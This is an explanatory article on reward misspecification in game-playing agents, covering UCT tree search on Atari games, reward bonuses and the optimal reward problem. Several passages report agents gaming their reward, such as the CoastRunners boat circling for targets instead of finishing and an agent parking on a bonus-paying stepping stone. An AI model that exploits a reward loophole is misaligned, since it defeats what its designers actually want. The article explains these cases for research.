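# Reward misspecification in game-playing agents: misleading scores and corrective bonuses

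## Scores, rewards and tree search

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the numerical reward that an artificial agent pursues and the behaviour that its designer wants from it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Games have long served as a testing ground because they already have a score, and the obvious choice is to have the agent maximise it. This often works, but an agent can play badly even when the score is exactly what its designer cares about, and it can also score well while ignoring what any human player would take to be the point of the game. One remedy, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and colleagues at the University of Michigan have worked on since about 2010, is to have the agent pursue the score plus a bonus, while still evaluating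 its play by the score alone.

### An Atari game as a decision problem

Much of the experimental work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents a software framework, built around an emulator of the console, that lets a single program play dozens of its games through one interface. In Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, shoots at fish and enemy submarines, picks up swimmers, and has to return to the surface before the air runs out.

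The *state* of the game is everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next, including where the submarine and the fish are, which way they are moving, and how much air remains. The console keeps nearly all of this in 128 bytes of memory. A single screen image is not a full state because it does not show which way a fish is swimming, so many agents receive the last few frames together. An *action* is one of the 18 things a player can do with the joystick and its button. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in every state. A *model* predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The usual formal description, a Markov decision process, assumes that this prediction requires only the current state and action, not the earlier history.

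In the Arcade Learning Environment, a planning agent can use the emulator as its model of the game. It saves the game's state, tries a few seconds of play, then restores the saved state and tries something else. The original version of the environment was deterministic, so this model was perfect.

That leaves the *reward*, a number that follows each action. Bellemare and colleagues typically used the change in score from one frame to the next. These changes add up to the final score, so an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards maximises the score. The games' developers also wrote the scoring rules decades earlier to entertain people, so the rules are independent of the experimenter, whereas a researcher who invents both the task and the reward can unintentionally make them suit the algorithm. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*,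 count this independence among the main reasons for using the games.

The sum of rewards along a course of play is its *return*. Agents usually work with a discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Researchers nevertheless report the plain, undiscounted score. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally do better on the plain score when they maximise the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off scoring. Many agents also keep only the sign of each score change, so that a gain of ten points and a gain of a thousand both become +1; this lets the same settings work across games whose scores differ wildly in scale. Even in ordinary practice, then, the number an agent maximises is already a little different from the number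 its designer reads off at the end, and designers accept the difference because it makes the agent play better or the experiment easier to run.

### How UCT chooses a move

An agent with a perfect model could in principle try every possible continuation, but 18 actions per frame and 60 frames per second give about 10⁷⁵ continuations for a single second of play. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", examines only a sample of them, concentrating on those that look good. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, built it on a classic problem about slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must divide the pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and those that have barely been tried. UCT treats each state it meets during the search as a separate row of machines, with one machine for each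 action.

Suppose the submarine is in mid-game and the agent has to choose its next move. The agent saves the current state, which becomes the root of a tree, and begins an imaginary game from there. Wherever it has already tried every action at least once, it picks the action *a* with the largest value of

Q(s,a,d) + c·√( log n(s,d) / n(s,a,d) )

Here *s* is the state and *d* is its depth, the number of steps below the root. Q(s,a,d) is the average return from that point onward over earlier samples in which the search took *a*. n(s,d) is the number of earlier visits to *s* at that depth, n(s,a,d) is the number of those visits on which the search took *a*, and *c* is a constant that the designer sets. The second term, the exploration term, is large for an action that the search has rarely taken and shrinks as the search takes it more often.

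Sooner or later the imaginary game reaches a state with an untried action. The search tries it, adds the resulting state to the tree and, in the common version, plays on at random until it reaches the planning depth H. It then works back up the path. For each action along the way it computes the discounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the sample and folds the result into the running average. After many samples the average stands at

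Q(s,a,d) = mean, over the samples that passed through (s,a,d), of Σ γ^(h−d) R(s_h,a_h), for h from d to H−1

where R is whatever reward function the agent plans with. The agent restores the saved state and starts another imaginary game, and so on until it has used up its budget of samples.

The agent then chooses its action using only the statistics at the root. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016), it takes the root action with the highest average return, as Kocsis and Szepesvári's agent does. Bellemare and colleagues' agent instead takes the root action that the search chose most often. The agent plays that one action in the real game, then plans afresh from the new state.

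A small example shows how the exploration term can change which action the search samples. Suppose *c* is 0.1, the value in both sets of Atari experiments, and the search has visited the root 100 times. It has taken action A 90 times with an average return of 0.50, and action B 10 times with an average of 0.46. The exploration term is about 0.023 for A and 0.068 for B, so the totals are 0.523 and 0.528, and the search samples B next even though A has the higher average return. If B's average stays at 0.46, A has the higher total again after two more samples of B.

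Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for a fixed planning depth and a suitable exploration term, the probability of picking a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of samples grows. Here, an action is wrong only if it is suboptimal for the reward that the search adds up within the planning depth. The proof does not cover points beyond that depth or establish that the reward was worth pursuing.

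Within those terms UCT is a strong player. Bellemare and colleagues gave it 500 simulations per move and a depth of 300 frames, or five seconds of play, and each decision took around 15 seconds to compute. In Seaquest it averaged 5,132 points. An exhaustive search that covered only about the next third of a second averaged 288, and the best of their learning agents, which had no model to plan with, averaged 665. UCT had the best or joint best score in 45 of 55 games. Guo and colleagues used only 100 samples per move and a depth of 100 frames, less than two seconds of play.

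### Two rewards and a bonus

R need not be the change in score, since UCT can average any numbers and steer towards the larger ones. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, point out that the designer normally uses a reward function to evaluate the agent's behaviour, while the agent uses the same function to guide that behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, observe that researchers seldom ask whether one function should do both.

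Pulling the two jobs apart takes two names. The *objective reward*, R^O, is the reward by which the designer judges the agent; in the Atari experiments it is the change in score. The *internal reward*, R^I, is the reward with which the agent actually plans or learns. The *reward bonus* is what the designer, or a learning algorithm, adds to get from one to the other:

R^I(s,a) = R^O(s,a) + bonus(s,a)

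In Seaquest, a designer might add a small bonus for moving upward when the air is low, even though this may not earn points immediately. The agent plans using the sum of the score and the bonus, but the designer keeps the bonus only if the score improves. Guo and colleagues state that the internal reward determines how the agent behaves and is judged only by the objective reward the agent earns.

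Such a bonus is different from UCT's exploration term, though the two are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues call the exploration term an "exploration bonus", and other researchers use the same phrase for rewards that an agent collects for novelty. The reward bonus is part of R, so it enters every return and every average, and it still counts when the agent compares the root values. The exploration term is separate from Q and affects which action the search samples next, but the agent drops it when choosing which action to take.

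In the example above, action B had an average return of 0.46 against 0.50 for action A. Raising *c* makes the search sample B more often, but if 0.46 is B's true worth, the agent will still play A. Suppose instead that *c* stays the same and taking B at the root earns a reward bonus of 0.05. Every sample that starts with B collects the bonus, so B's average rises to 0.51 and the agent plays B. More sampling will not reverse this, because B is the better move under the internal reward. Whether B is also better under the score depends on whether the bonus was a good one.

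This separation is less clean when the search has a small budget, because a bonus raises averages and so attracts samples, and an average depends partly on which continuations the search happened to try. The difference is clearer with many samples. According to Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, UCT's root values then converge, for an appropriate *c*, to those of a complete search to the same depth. Switching to another appropriate *c* changes how the search samples but not the values it converges to, while changing the reward function generally changes those values.

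### Two ways for a score to fail

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road full of cars and scores by getting it to the other side, so the score rewards the intended goal. Yet Bellemare and colleagues' UCT agent averaged 0.4 points, while an agent that held a single joystick input for the whole game scored 21. Points in Freeway are too rare to guide a search of that size. A search with too little depth or too few samples can also go wrong in several other ways, even when the score is correct.

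The opposite problem is a score that is easy to follow but rewards the wrong behaviour. Machado and colleagues report that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Because such an agent is already good at earning reward, a better search would only find a higher-scoring loop.

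An agent's behaviour does not always show whether the fault lies in the score or in the agent's own limits. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues had to cap the length of a game because an agent could keep it going for ever by refusing to serve. Random play lost by 24 points, their learning agents ended close to zero, and none of them beat an agent that lost nothing because it repeated one fixed input and never really played. Although this looks like a loophole in the scoring, UCT averaged 2.8 in the same game with the same score, so playing scores higher than refusing to serve, and an agent strong enough to discover this would play tennis. The fault lies in the actual agent's limits if an agent without limits would do what the designer wants with the same reward, and in the score if it would do something else, such as circle for targets.

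People use "misspecification" for two different problems, which causes much confusion. In the stricter sense, used by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a reward function is misspecified when it departs from the true one and so fails to express the goal. The looser sense also covers a correct score that a limited agent cannot use well, although the Michigan group prefers to call this a problem of the agent's limitations or "boundedness". The remedies have little in common. When a correct score misleads a weak search, the designer can search deeper, estimate what lies beyond the planning depth, or add a bonus, and then use the score to check whether the change helped. But if the score is the wrong goal, a bonus tuned to raise it will make the problem worse, and the designer needs other evidence of what good play is.

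A careless bonus can also turn the milder problem into the more serious one. Marklund and colleagues describe a world with three states. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has a reward of −1, and a goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state for a long time. Suppose a designer gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. An agent that maximises its average reward will then stay on the stepping stone, because M/20 at every step averages more than an occasional M. By the true reward it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in that world. A bonus for surfacing in Seaquest could similarly keep the submarine at the surface, if the bonus were large enough and the agent could collect it repeatedly.

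## How a correct score misleads a limited search

Even when the score is correct, a planner has to choose moves using estimates of future points, and those estimates can be wrong. Sorg and colleagues trace UCT's errors to three sources: the search stops at a fixed depth, it averages over a small random sample, and its early samples follow poor play.

They separate these errors by comparing UCT with two simpler planners. Full finite-horizon planning considers every continuation up to the planning depth and uses exact probabilities, so its only error comes from stopping at that depth. Sparse Sampling builds a tree of the same uniform depth but samples only a few outcomes of each action, which adds noise. UCT has both sources of error, and it must also choose which actions to sample before it has good estimates of any of them.

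### Points beyond the planning depth

A search that looks three steps ahead might have to compare two moves. Move A scores 1 point now, but the player dies at step five without scoring again. Move B scores nothing now and 10 points at step five. Discounting makes little difference here and can be left out.

A earns 1 and B earns 0 in the first three steps, so a search that stops there picks A, even though over five steps A still earns 1 and B earns 10. Dying deducts no points and only ends the chance of earning more, so nothing in the first three steps lowers A's score. Even a million samples would give the same three-step scores, and UCT's convergence proof guarantees only that the search will settle on A.

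A five-step search would choose correctly, and so would a three-step search with a bonus of −2 on move A, which lowers A's total to −1. Any penalty larger than 1 would work. The bonus lets the search count at step one a consequence that occurs at step five. It must apply only to this move in this state, because the same quick point may be harmless in another state, where a blanket penalty would make the search pass it up. Adding an estimate of future return where the search stops could also fix this case.

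The same pattern occurs in the Atari games. In Q\*bert, Guo and colleagues found that the score does not change while the character falls off the pyramid, and that the agent loses the life only many steps later. Their learned bonuses discourage the moves that lead to the fall.

### Averages over poor play

Noise is the most familiar error. The typical gap between an average and the true value shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. Even a deterministic game produces noise, because the search picks moves at random once it leaves its tree.

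Noise in the estimates can also cause consistent overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each is independently estimated at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Sparse Sampling takes such a maximum at every level of its tree, and Sorg and colleagues point out that these errors compound on the way up to the root.

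UCT's averages avoid much of this inflation, but they include samples taken before the search found a good way to continue. Sorg and colleagues call the resulting error *search control bias*.

For example, suppose a move has four continuations worth 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the alternative is a safe move worth 3. The agent will choose the continuation itself, so the first move is worth 10. But after one sample of each continuation, the move's average is 2.5, and an agent that had to act then would choose the safe move. Even 4,000 evenly spread samples would give the same average, because 2.5 is the move's value to a player who continues at random. A bonus of +4 on the good continuation raises its score to 14 and the move's average to 3.5, so the agent picks the better move.

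Without the bonus, one more sample of the good continuation would be enough, because it would raise the better move's average to 4. But the search can take a long time to return to that move. If the rewards are rescaled so that 10 counts as 1, and the exploration constant *c* is 0.1, the better move averages 0.25 against the safe move's 0.3, and UCT returns to it only after sampling the safe move 21 times. If UCT has sampled the better move only once and found a continuation worth nothing, it will sample the safe move about 9,750 times before trying the better move again, far more than the 100 samples per decision that Guo and colleagues' agents had.

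With *c* = 1 the wait would be two samples. But a large *c* also keeps sending samples to the worthless continuations, which hold the average down. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) describes this opposite failure in searches limited to tens to hundreds of evaluations. When the rewards lie close together, the exploration term outweighs the differences between them, so every branch looks about equally promising and UCT builds a wide, shallow tree.

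Recovering from a bad start has a price that is easy to work out. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman do so in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a 2010 paper on UCT in two-player games. If *n* samples have left a move's average at *v*, and every later sample returns the maximum of 1, then raising the average to a target τ takes

n(τ − v) / (1 − τ)

further samples. After 100 samples averaging 0.2, reaching 0.7 takes 167 more; after 1,000 such samples it takes 1,667. The longer the search has followed poor play, the longer it needs to undo the damage. In one set of artificial games with planted winning strategies, UCT needed about 560 samples to settle on the win when its first estimates pointed the right way and about 3,800 when they pointed the wrong way.

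### Traps within reach of the search

A search can miss something that lies within its planning depth. Chess is a good place to test this, because an exhaustive search can establish the right answer. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, another paper from the same year by Ramanujan and colleagues, defines a level-*k* trap as a position, reached by one careless move, from which the opponent has a forced win *k* moves deep. Such traps are common. Roughly 12% of positions taken 47 half-moves into grandmaster games had one at level five or shallower.

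With as much search effort as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap, UCT recognised traps at level three but usually missed those at level five and beyond. In one position with a level-five trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and the move it preferred at −0.056, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. Even when UCT started inside the trap and had ten times the effort, its estimate stayed above −0.15. Nearly 70% of its samples were of positions deeper than level five, so a deeper search would not have helped.

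This result applies only partly to Atari. A chess opponent keeps switching replies, so the search has to find an answer to each one. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that in a single-player game, the number of critical choices matters but their depth does not. The result is therefore much less worrying for a game with one or two decisive moments than for one in which every step is decisive.

Coquelin and Munos constructed a single-player example of that second kind in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). The best path is a chain of *D* steps. With *D* = 25, leaving the chain at the first step gives a reward of 0.96, leaving at the second gives 0.92, and so on down to 0 at the last, while staying to the end gives 1. Samples that follow the best path further before leaving it therefore get lower rewards, and the averages steer the search away from the best result. They showed that the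 number of samples UCT needs before it first reaches the reward of 1 can grow as a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^…)), whose height increases with *D*.

Their proof had a gap. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repaired it and also proved a double-exponential bound for the selection rule in AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, assuming that its neural network has no preference between the two actions. A variant of UCT that explores more needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ samples for a chain of 25 steps, whereas breadth-first search would need about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million.

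The exploration term causes this because it suits slot machines with fixed odds. In a tree, a move's rewards change as the search below it gets better at choosing, so early on the average plus the exploration term can fall well short of the move's true value. Coquelin and Munos propose a safe version with a much larger term near the root, but it samples both branches almost equally for a very long time, even when one contains only zeros and the other only ones.

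Another approach is to add a reward bonus. If each step along the right path earned an extra 0.05, leaving the path one step later would return 0.01 more instead of 0.04 less, and the averages would lead the search to the end of the chain. But whoever sets the bonus has to know or learn which path to reward.

In a deterministic game, this worst-case bound does not apply to a search that remembers finished courses of play and never repeats them, as Orseau and Munos note. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) tests a rival method on the same chain and warns that such examples do not show the method is better in general. Even so, they show that UCT's convergence proof gives no useful assurance about a budget of a few hundred samples.

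### More samples or more depth

More samples reduce the noise, and in the long run they also reduce search control bias, because UCT gradually concentrates on the better continuations. However, they still miss points beyond the planning depth. A deeper search can include those points but tends to make the other two errors worse. Each sample includes more random steps, so its return varies more, and the same budget has to cover a far larger tree. With four actions, there are about a thousand sequences of five moves and about a billion of fifteen.

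Sorg and colleagues observed both effects in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. With the objective reward alone, Sparse Sampling did better at depth three than at depth one. They then removed the stopping error by adding the exact future value of each state where the search stopped. With this correction, depth one did better than depth three, as one would expect if the extra depth had been adding error.

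In the Atari games, the stopping error seems to be the larger problem. Guo and colleagues doubled either the depth or the number of samples of a UCT agent that planned on the score alone. Doubling the depth raised the average score in 23 of 25 games, though often by less than the margin of error. It beat doubling the samples in 19 games. In Breakout, doubling the depth raised the score from 48 to 516, while doubling the samples raised it only to 79. Centipede is the clear exception, since doubling the depth lowered the score from 4,450 to 2,771. Added noise would explain the drop, but Guo and colleagues did not investigate its cause.

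Extra samples can also make a search choose worse moves, at least for a while. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) built artificial two-player games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. When every wrong move did, UCT's choices got worse as they raised its budget from 10 samples towards 100,000. When only about half of the wrong moves did, the effect almost vanished. They also proved that the effect can occur even when UCT receives the true value of every position it visits, provided *c* is large enough. In that case the averaging alone causes the error, because far down the tree, good and bad branches contain nearly the same mixture of won and lost positions. Whether real games produce the effect is an open question.

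### When every sample scores zero

In many games, unlike the examples so far, the typical sample contains no points, not even misleading ones. Every average is then zero, so only the exploration term guides the search, and it spreads the samples evenly.

*The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) shows how severe this problem can be, using another chain. At each step, one action ends the game with no reward and the other moves one step along. Only the last step gives a reward, of 1. A chain of 25 steps has 26 possible courses of play, so an exhaustive search could try them all. UCT-style search loses about half its samples at each step, so roughly one in 34 million reaches the reward. In the paper's tests, standard search made progress on a chain of length 10 but learned nothing at lengths 25, 50 and 100. UCT probably does so much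 worse than a fixed joystick input in Freeway for a similar reason. Crossing the road takes a long run of upward moves, and sampling the actions evenly rarely produces one.

The remedy keeps the score and changes the exploration term. The search estimates how much of the tree below each action is unexplored, and explores less where little remains. An action that ends the game at once needs only one visit, so more samples go down the chain, and the modified search learned at all four chain lengths. A second version also stops the search from expanding a state that has already occurred in the same sample, so it doesn't step back and forth.

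Another approach is to track what the agent does not yet know. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and Vadocz, 2022) carries a learned model's uncertainty up through the search tree along with the values. This search solves versions of Deep Sea, a standard sparse-reward test, that the ordinary search used by AlphaZero and its successor MuZero practically cannot solve.

The strongest recent results on Atari games with sparse rewards come from a tree search that drops UCT's averages. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of a game in parallel, each making short bursts of mostly repeated random actions. When the player dies in one copy, the program restarts that copy from the surviving copy with the highest score. Most copies usually have the same score, so the program breaks ties by choosing the copy in the least familiar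 state, which it identifies by how badly a neural network predicts a fixed function of the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with very widely spaced rewards, the search found trajectories that averaged 98,249 points. A policy they then trained from those trajectories averaged 196,312, against 43,791 for Go-Explore, the best earlier method that used no special knowledge of the game.

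Unlike a reward bonus, the measure of unfamiliarity only breaks ties and can never outweigh a point. But when Mhammedi and Cohan removed it and chose between copies by score alone, exploration in Montezuma's Revenge failed.

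## Giving a limited agent a reward that differs from the designer's

A 2-point penalty on a fatal move makes a three-step search avoid it, but someone has to know already that the move is fatal, and usually nobody does. The designer can instead try many reward functions, watch how the agent plays with each, and keep the one that earns the highest objective reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalized this search as what is now called the optimal reward problem.

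### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes it as

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) ], with h drawn from M⟨G(R)⟩

G(R) is the agent when it plans or learns with the reward function R. Running it in the environment M produces a history h of observations and actions, and U(h) is the objective return of that history. E is the average over random outcomes, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to try.

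If 𝓡 contains the objective reward, R* cannot be worse than it, because R* is by definition the best reward in 𝓡. This does not show that 𝓡 contains anything better than the objective reward. A real search also relies on noisy trials, in which a poor candidate can score well by luck.

The equation includes the agent as well as the task, so two agents in the same environment may need different rewards. Sorg demonstrates this in a small grid world called Fish-or-Bait. One corner has an endless supply of worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, and another has fish, worth 1 each. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it, and use it as bait. The agent is a Q-learner, which learns by trial and error how much return to expect from each action in each state. It needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

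Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward function then strongly rewards worms and heavily penalizes fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps on, it rewards fish and penalizes worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait. Sorg also tested rewards that kept the designer's ranking, adding whatever constant worked best. With those, the agent did not benefit from fishing until its lifetime reached 40,000 steps.

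So the best reward for a limited agent can contradict the designer's own preferences. It also depends on how long the agent lives. The reward tuned for a lifetime of 25,000 steps keeps the agent eating worms however long it lives, so a designer who extends the agent's life has to choose the reward again.

### The argument from evolution

Singh and colleagues approached this problem through biology. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but animals find food, sex and play rewarding in themselves. In the equation's terms, fitness is the objective return, evolution searches over reward functions, and each animal learns during its life from the reward function it was born with.

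Economists had already asked why evolution would produce such indirect motives. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent that can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival and reproduction, with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The agent sees only a noisy signal of each probability and converts both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is more reliable than the other. If success is worth 1 to the agent, δ is its estimate of p − q, and y is the pleasure of eating itself, it accepts when

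y + δ > 0

The agent should accept whenever p − q is above zero. If it interprets its signals perfectly, y should therefore be 0, because any pleasure in eating could only cause mistakes. A nonzero y is almost always better when the agent's estimates are flawed.

That value should cover only the part of eating's benefit that the agent's estimates miss, not the average benefit. It matters only in close decisions, where a small y can change the outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an agent needs no separate taste for courtship if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. The penalty on the fatal move follows the same logic, since it supplies a consequence that the search leaves out.

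Singh and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learners in a six-by-six grid that had food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised fitness by 1. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Of 3,240 reward functions, the best penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and by 0.01 when it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food penalised thirst. The best extra penalty for thirst was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent neglected to eat.

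For a second experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed two boxes in the grid. An agent could eat from a box only in the step just after opening it, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, something like play, and already knew how to get food when it appeared. Under other rewards, agents kept the boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

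These results explain how a reward for something useless in itself can raise fitness, but they don't justify inventing such rewards by hand. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to express what they want, not how to achieve it. Barto, who co-wrote both papers, and his colleagues still call this good advice for anyone relying on intuition, because they found their own rewards through an extensive search.

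### Separating the agent's limits from its reward

Sorg and colleagues define six types of agent to distinguish an agent's reward from its other settings, such as planning depth, learning rate or memory. The table describes each type by the reward it pursues and how freely the designer can choose its other settings.

| Reward the agent pursues | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings without limits |
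|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | Conventional agent | Best conventional agent | Unlimited conventional agent |
| Best internal reward | Agent with optimised reward | Boundedly optimal agent | Unlimited agent with optimised reward |

Performance never falls from left to right or from top to bottom, because each step gives the designer more options. For the middle column, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments the boundedly optimal agent strictly outperforms the best conventional one, which would mean that a better reward recovers some of the performance lost to the agent's limits.

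In the right-hand column they expect no difference. Sorg explains that an agent without limits already earns as much objective reward as possible, so giving it a different reward cannot increase that total. "Without limits" here means that the designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions, so an agent with unlimited planning depth but a poor memory does not qualify.

Finding the best settings within realistic limits is intractable, so the experiments use the left-hand column and compare a conventional agent with one that has the same settings and an optimised reward. This is weaker evidence, because better settings might have helped the conventional agent just as much.

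### Foraging with too little foresight

In the first experiment, a bird lives in a three-by-three grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors that connect only at the left, and a worm lies at the right end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten, and the designer cares about the long-run average reward per step. The bird sees the whole grid, learns a model of its world from experience, and considers every sequence of actions up to its planning depth. From the worst position, it must look eight steps ahead to find any objective reward.

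A bird that looks only three steps ahead often finds nothing. All its actions then have the same value, and it picks one at random. Sorg and colleagues gave it a bonus proportional to

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. It contains no information about the worm. It only sends the bird to places it has not visited lately, until the worm comes within range of the search.

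The researchers optimised the weights on food and on this bonus separately for every planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested each result over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bird does no planning and moves at random whatever its reward is, so the bonus made no difference. From depth 8 the objective reward produced the best possible behaviour, as the conjecture predicts. At depths 1 to 7 the bonus helped considerably, and in some cases a bird with the bonus did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead without it.

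A bonus therefore helps only an agent that is limited enough to need it and capable enough to act on it, so the benefit does not always grow as the agent gets weaker.

### Foraging for food the agent cannot see

The second experiment uses the same grid but hides the worm unless the bird is standing on it. This time the planning depth is effectively unlimited, but the bird mistakenly treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so its model has no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

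| Agent | Objective reward per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objective reward only | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | about 13 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | about 9 |

With the objective reward alone, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it kept returning to the same spot. Deeper search could not help, because the search was already as deep as was useful and relied on a bad model.

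The best internal reward gave the recency bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The bonus had to be that large to overcome the model's false predictions of food nearby. The result also held over much shorter lives of 10,000 steps, in which Singh and colleagues' birds ate an average of 409 worms with these weights, 61 with random movement and about 1 with the objective reward.

Many exploration bonuses fade as the agent learns, but this one has to last because the worm keeps moving and the bird must keep searching for as long as it lives. Potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged, could not produce this lasting change in behaviour.

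Part of the gain comes from memory rather than from the change of goal. Calculating c requires a record of when the bird last took each action, which the bird's planner doesn't otherwise have. The bonus gives the planner a summary of that history as a reward. This is a legitimate way to improve an agent, but it means the agent with the bonus has information that the agent with the objective reward lacks.

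### Faulty models and a swinging arm

In the third experiment, the bird is limited by a model that is wrong in one place. The centre of the grid is a dark room that covers two squares, and the bird's location sensor cannot tell them apart. A bird with the objective reward keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the reward, one for transitions that the model has recently predicted badly and one for actions that the bird has seldom tried. The search selected a heavy penalty for the first and a small reward for the second. Without the small reward, a bird that avoids whatever it cannot predict might never build a model, because every model predicts badly at first.

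With the bonus, objective reward per step rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 earned by the best possible route around the room. The bird learned to avoid its blind spot, though the bonus did not remove it. An unbounded agent would probably walk through the room and earn more, but Sorg did not build one for this world.

The fourth experiment replaces the dark room with a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. In the bird's model, movement does not depend on where the worm is, so the bird keeps trying to push through. The best internal reward raised the average from 0.0335 to 0.0806, compared with 0.0826 for the best route around the fan. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the two optimised rewards, the one from the dark room earned 0.0782 in the windy world, and the one from the windy world earned 0.0896 in the dark room. Even a version with rounded weights worked well in both.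 These weights did not need the precise tuning that the thirst penalty did, so how much precision a bonus needs seems to vary from case to case. The two worlds are similar, though, and the researchers describe the transfer as a small, preliminary result.

The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem rather than one built for the study. Acrobot is a two-part arm that hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the joint between the parts. The agent has to swing the tip above a line in as few steps as possible, so the objective reward is −1 per step. The agent uses Q-learning and divides the arm's angles and speeds into bins. The best internal reward was roughly the tip's height minus 0.1, where height runs from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. This reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, which had two bins per dimension. At many resolutions, changing the reward improved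 the agent more than changing the number of bins did, which partly answers the concern that better settings would have helped just as much.

This reward is also an example of one that suits a particular agent. The actual learner finished the task faster with it, but a more capable controller might learn to hold the tip just below the line instead. It would collect about 0.4 at every step for as long as it stayed there, and finishing the task would end those rewards.

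### How far the evidence supports the claim

Sorg and colleagues conclude from these experiments that, because agents are often limited, designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own, and that the right goals depend on the limits. The experiments support the second claim well. Birds with too little foresight or memory needed a reward that kept them moving, while birds with a faulty model needed one that kept them away from certain places. A bonus for the unfamiliar would help little in the dark room if it kept sending the bird back inside.

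The evidence that a different reward often helps is weaker. The researchers built four of the five environments to expose a particular weakness, then chose bonus features that they expected to compensate for it. This is a sound way to show that a better reward can exist, but not how common such cases are or whether a designer who had not diagnosed the weakness would find the right features. They also tested most of the rewards in the same environment where they had tuned them.

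### What it costs to find the reward

For all of these results, searching for a reward function takes computation that the designer might do better to spend on deeper planning. Sorg's thesis leaves this comparison largely to future work and adds that computing the bonus can also take a lot of computation. It gives an extreme case in which the reward is 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for every other action. A planner that looks one step ahead will then follow any policy the designer likes, but only because the reward function does all the computation needed to choose actions.

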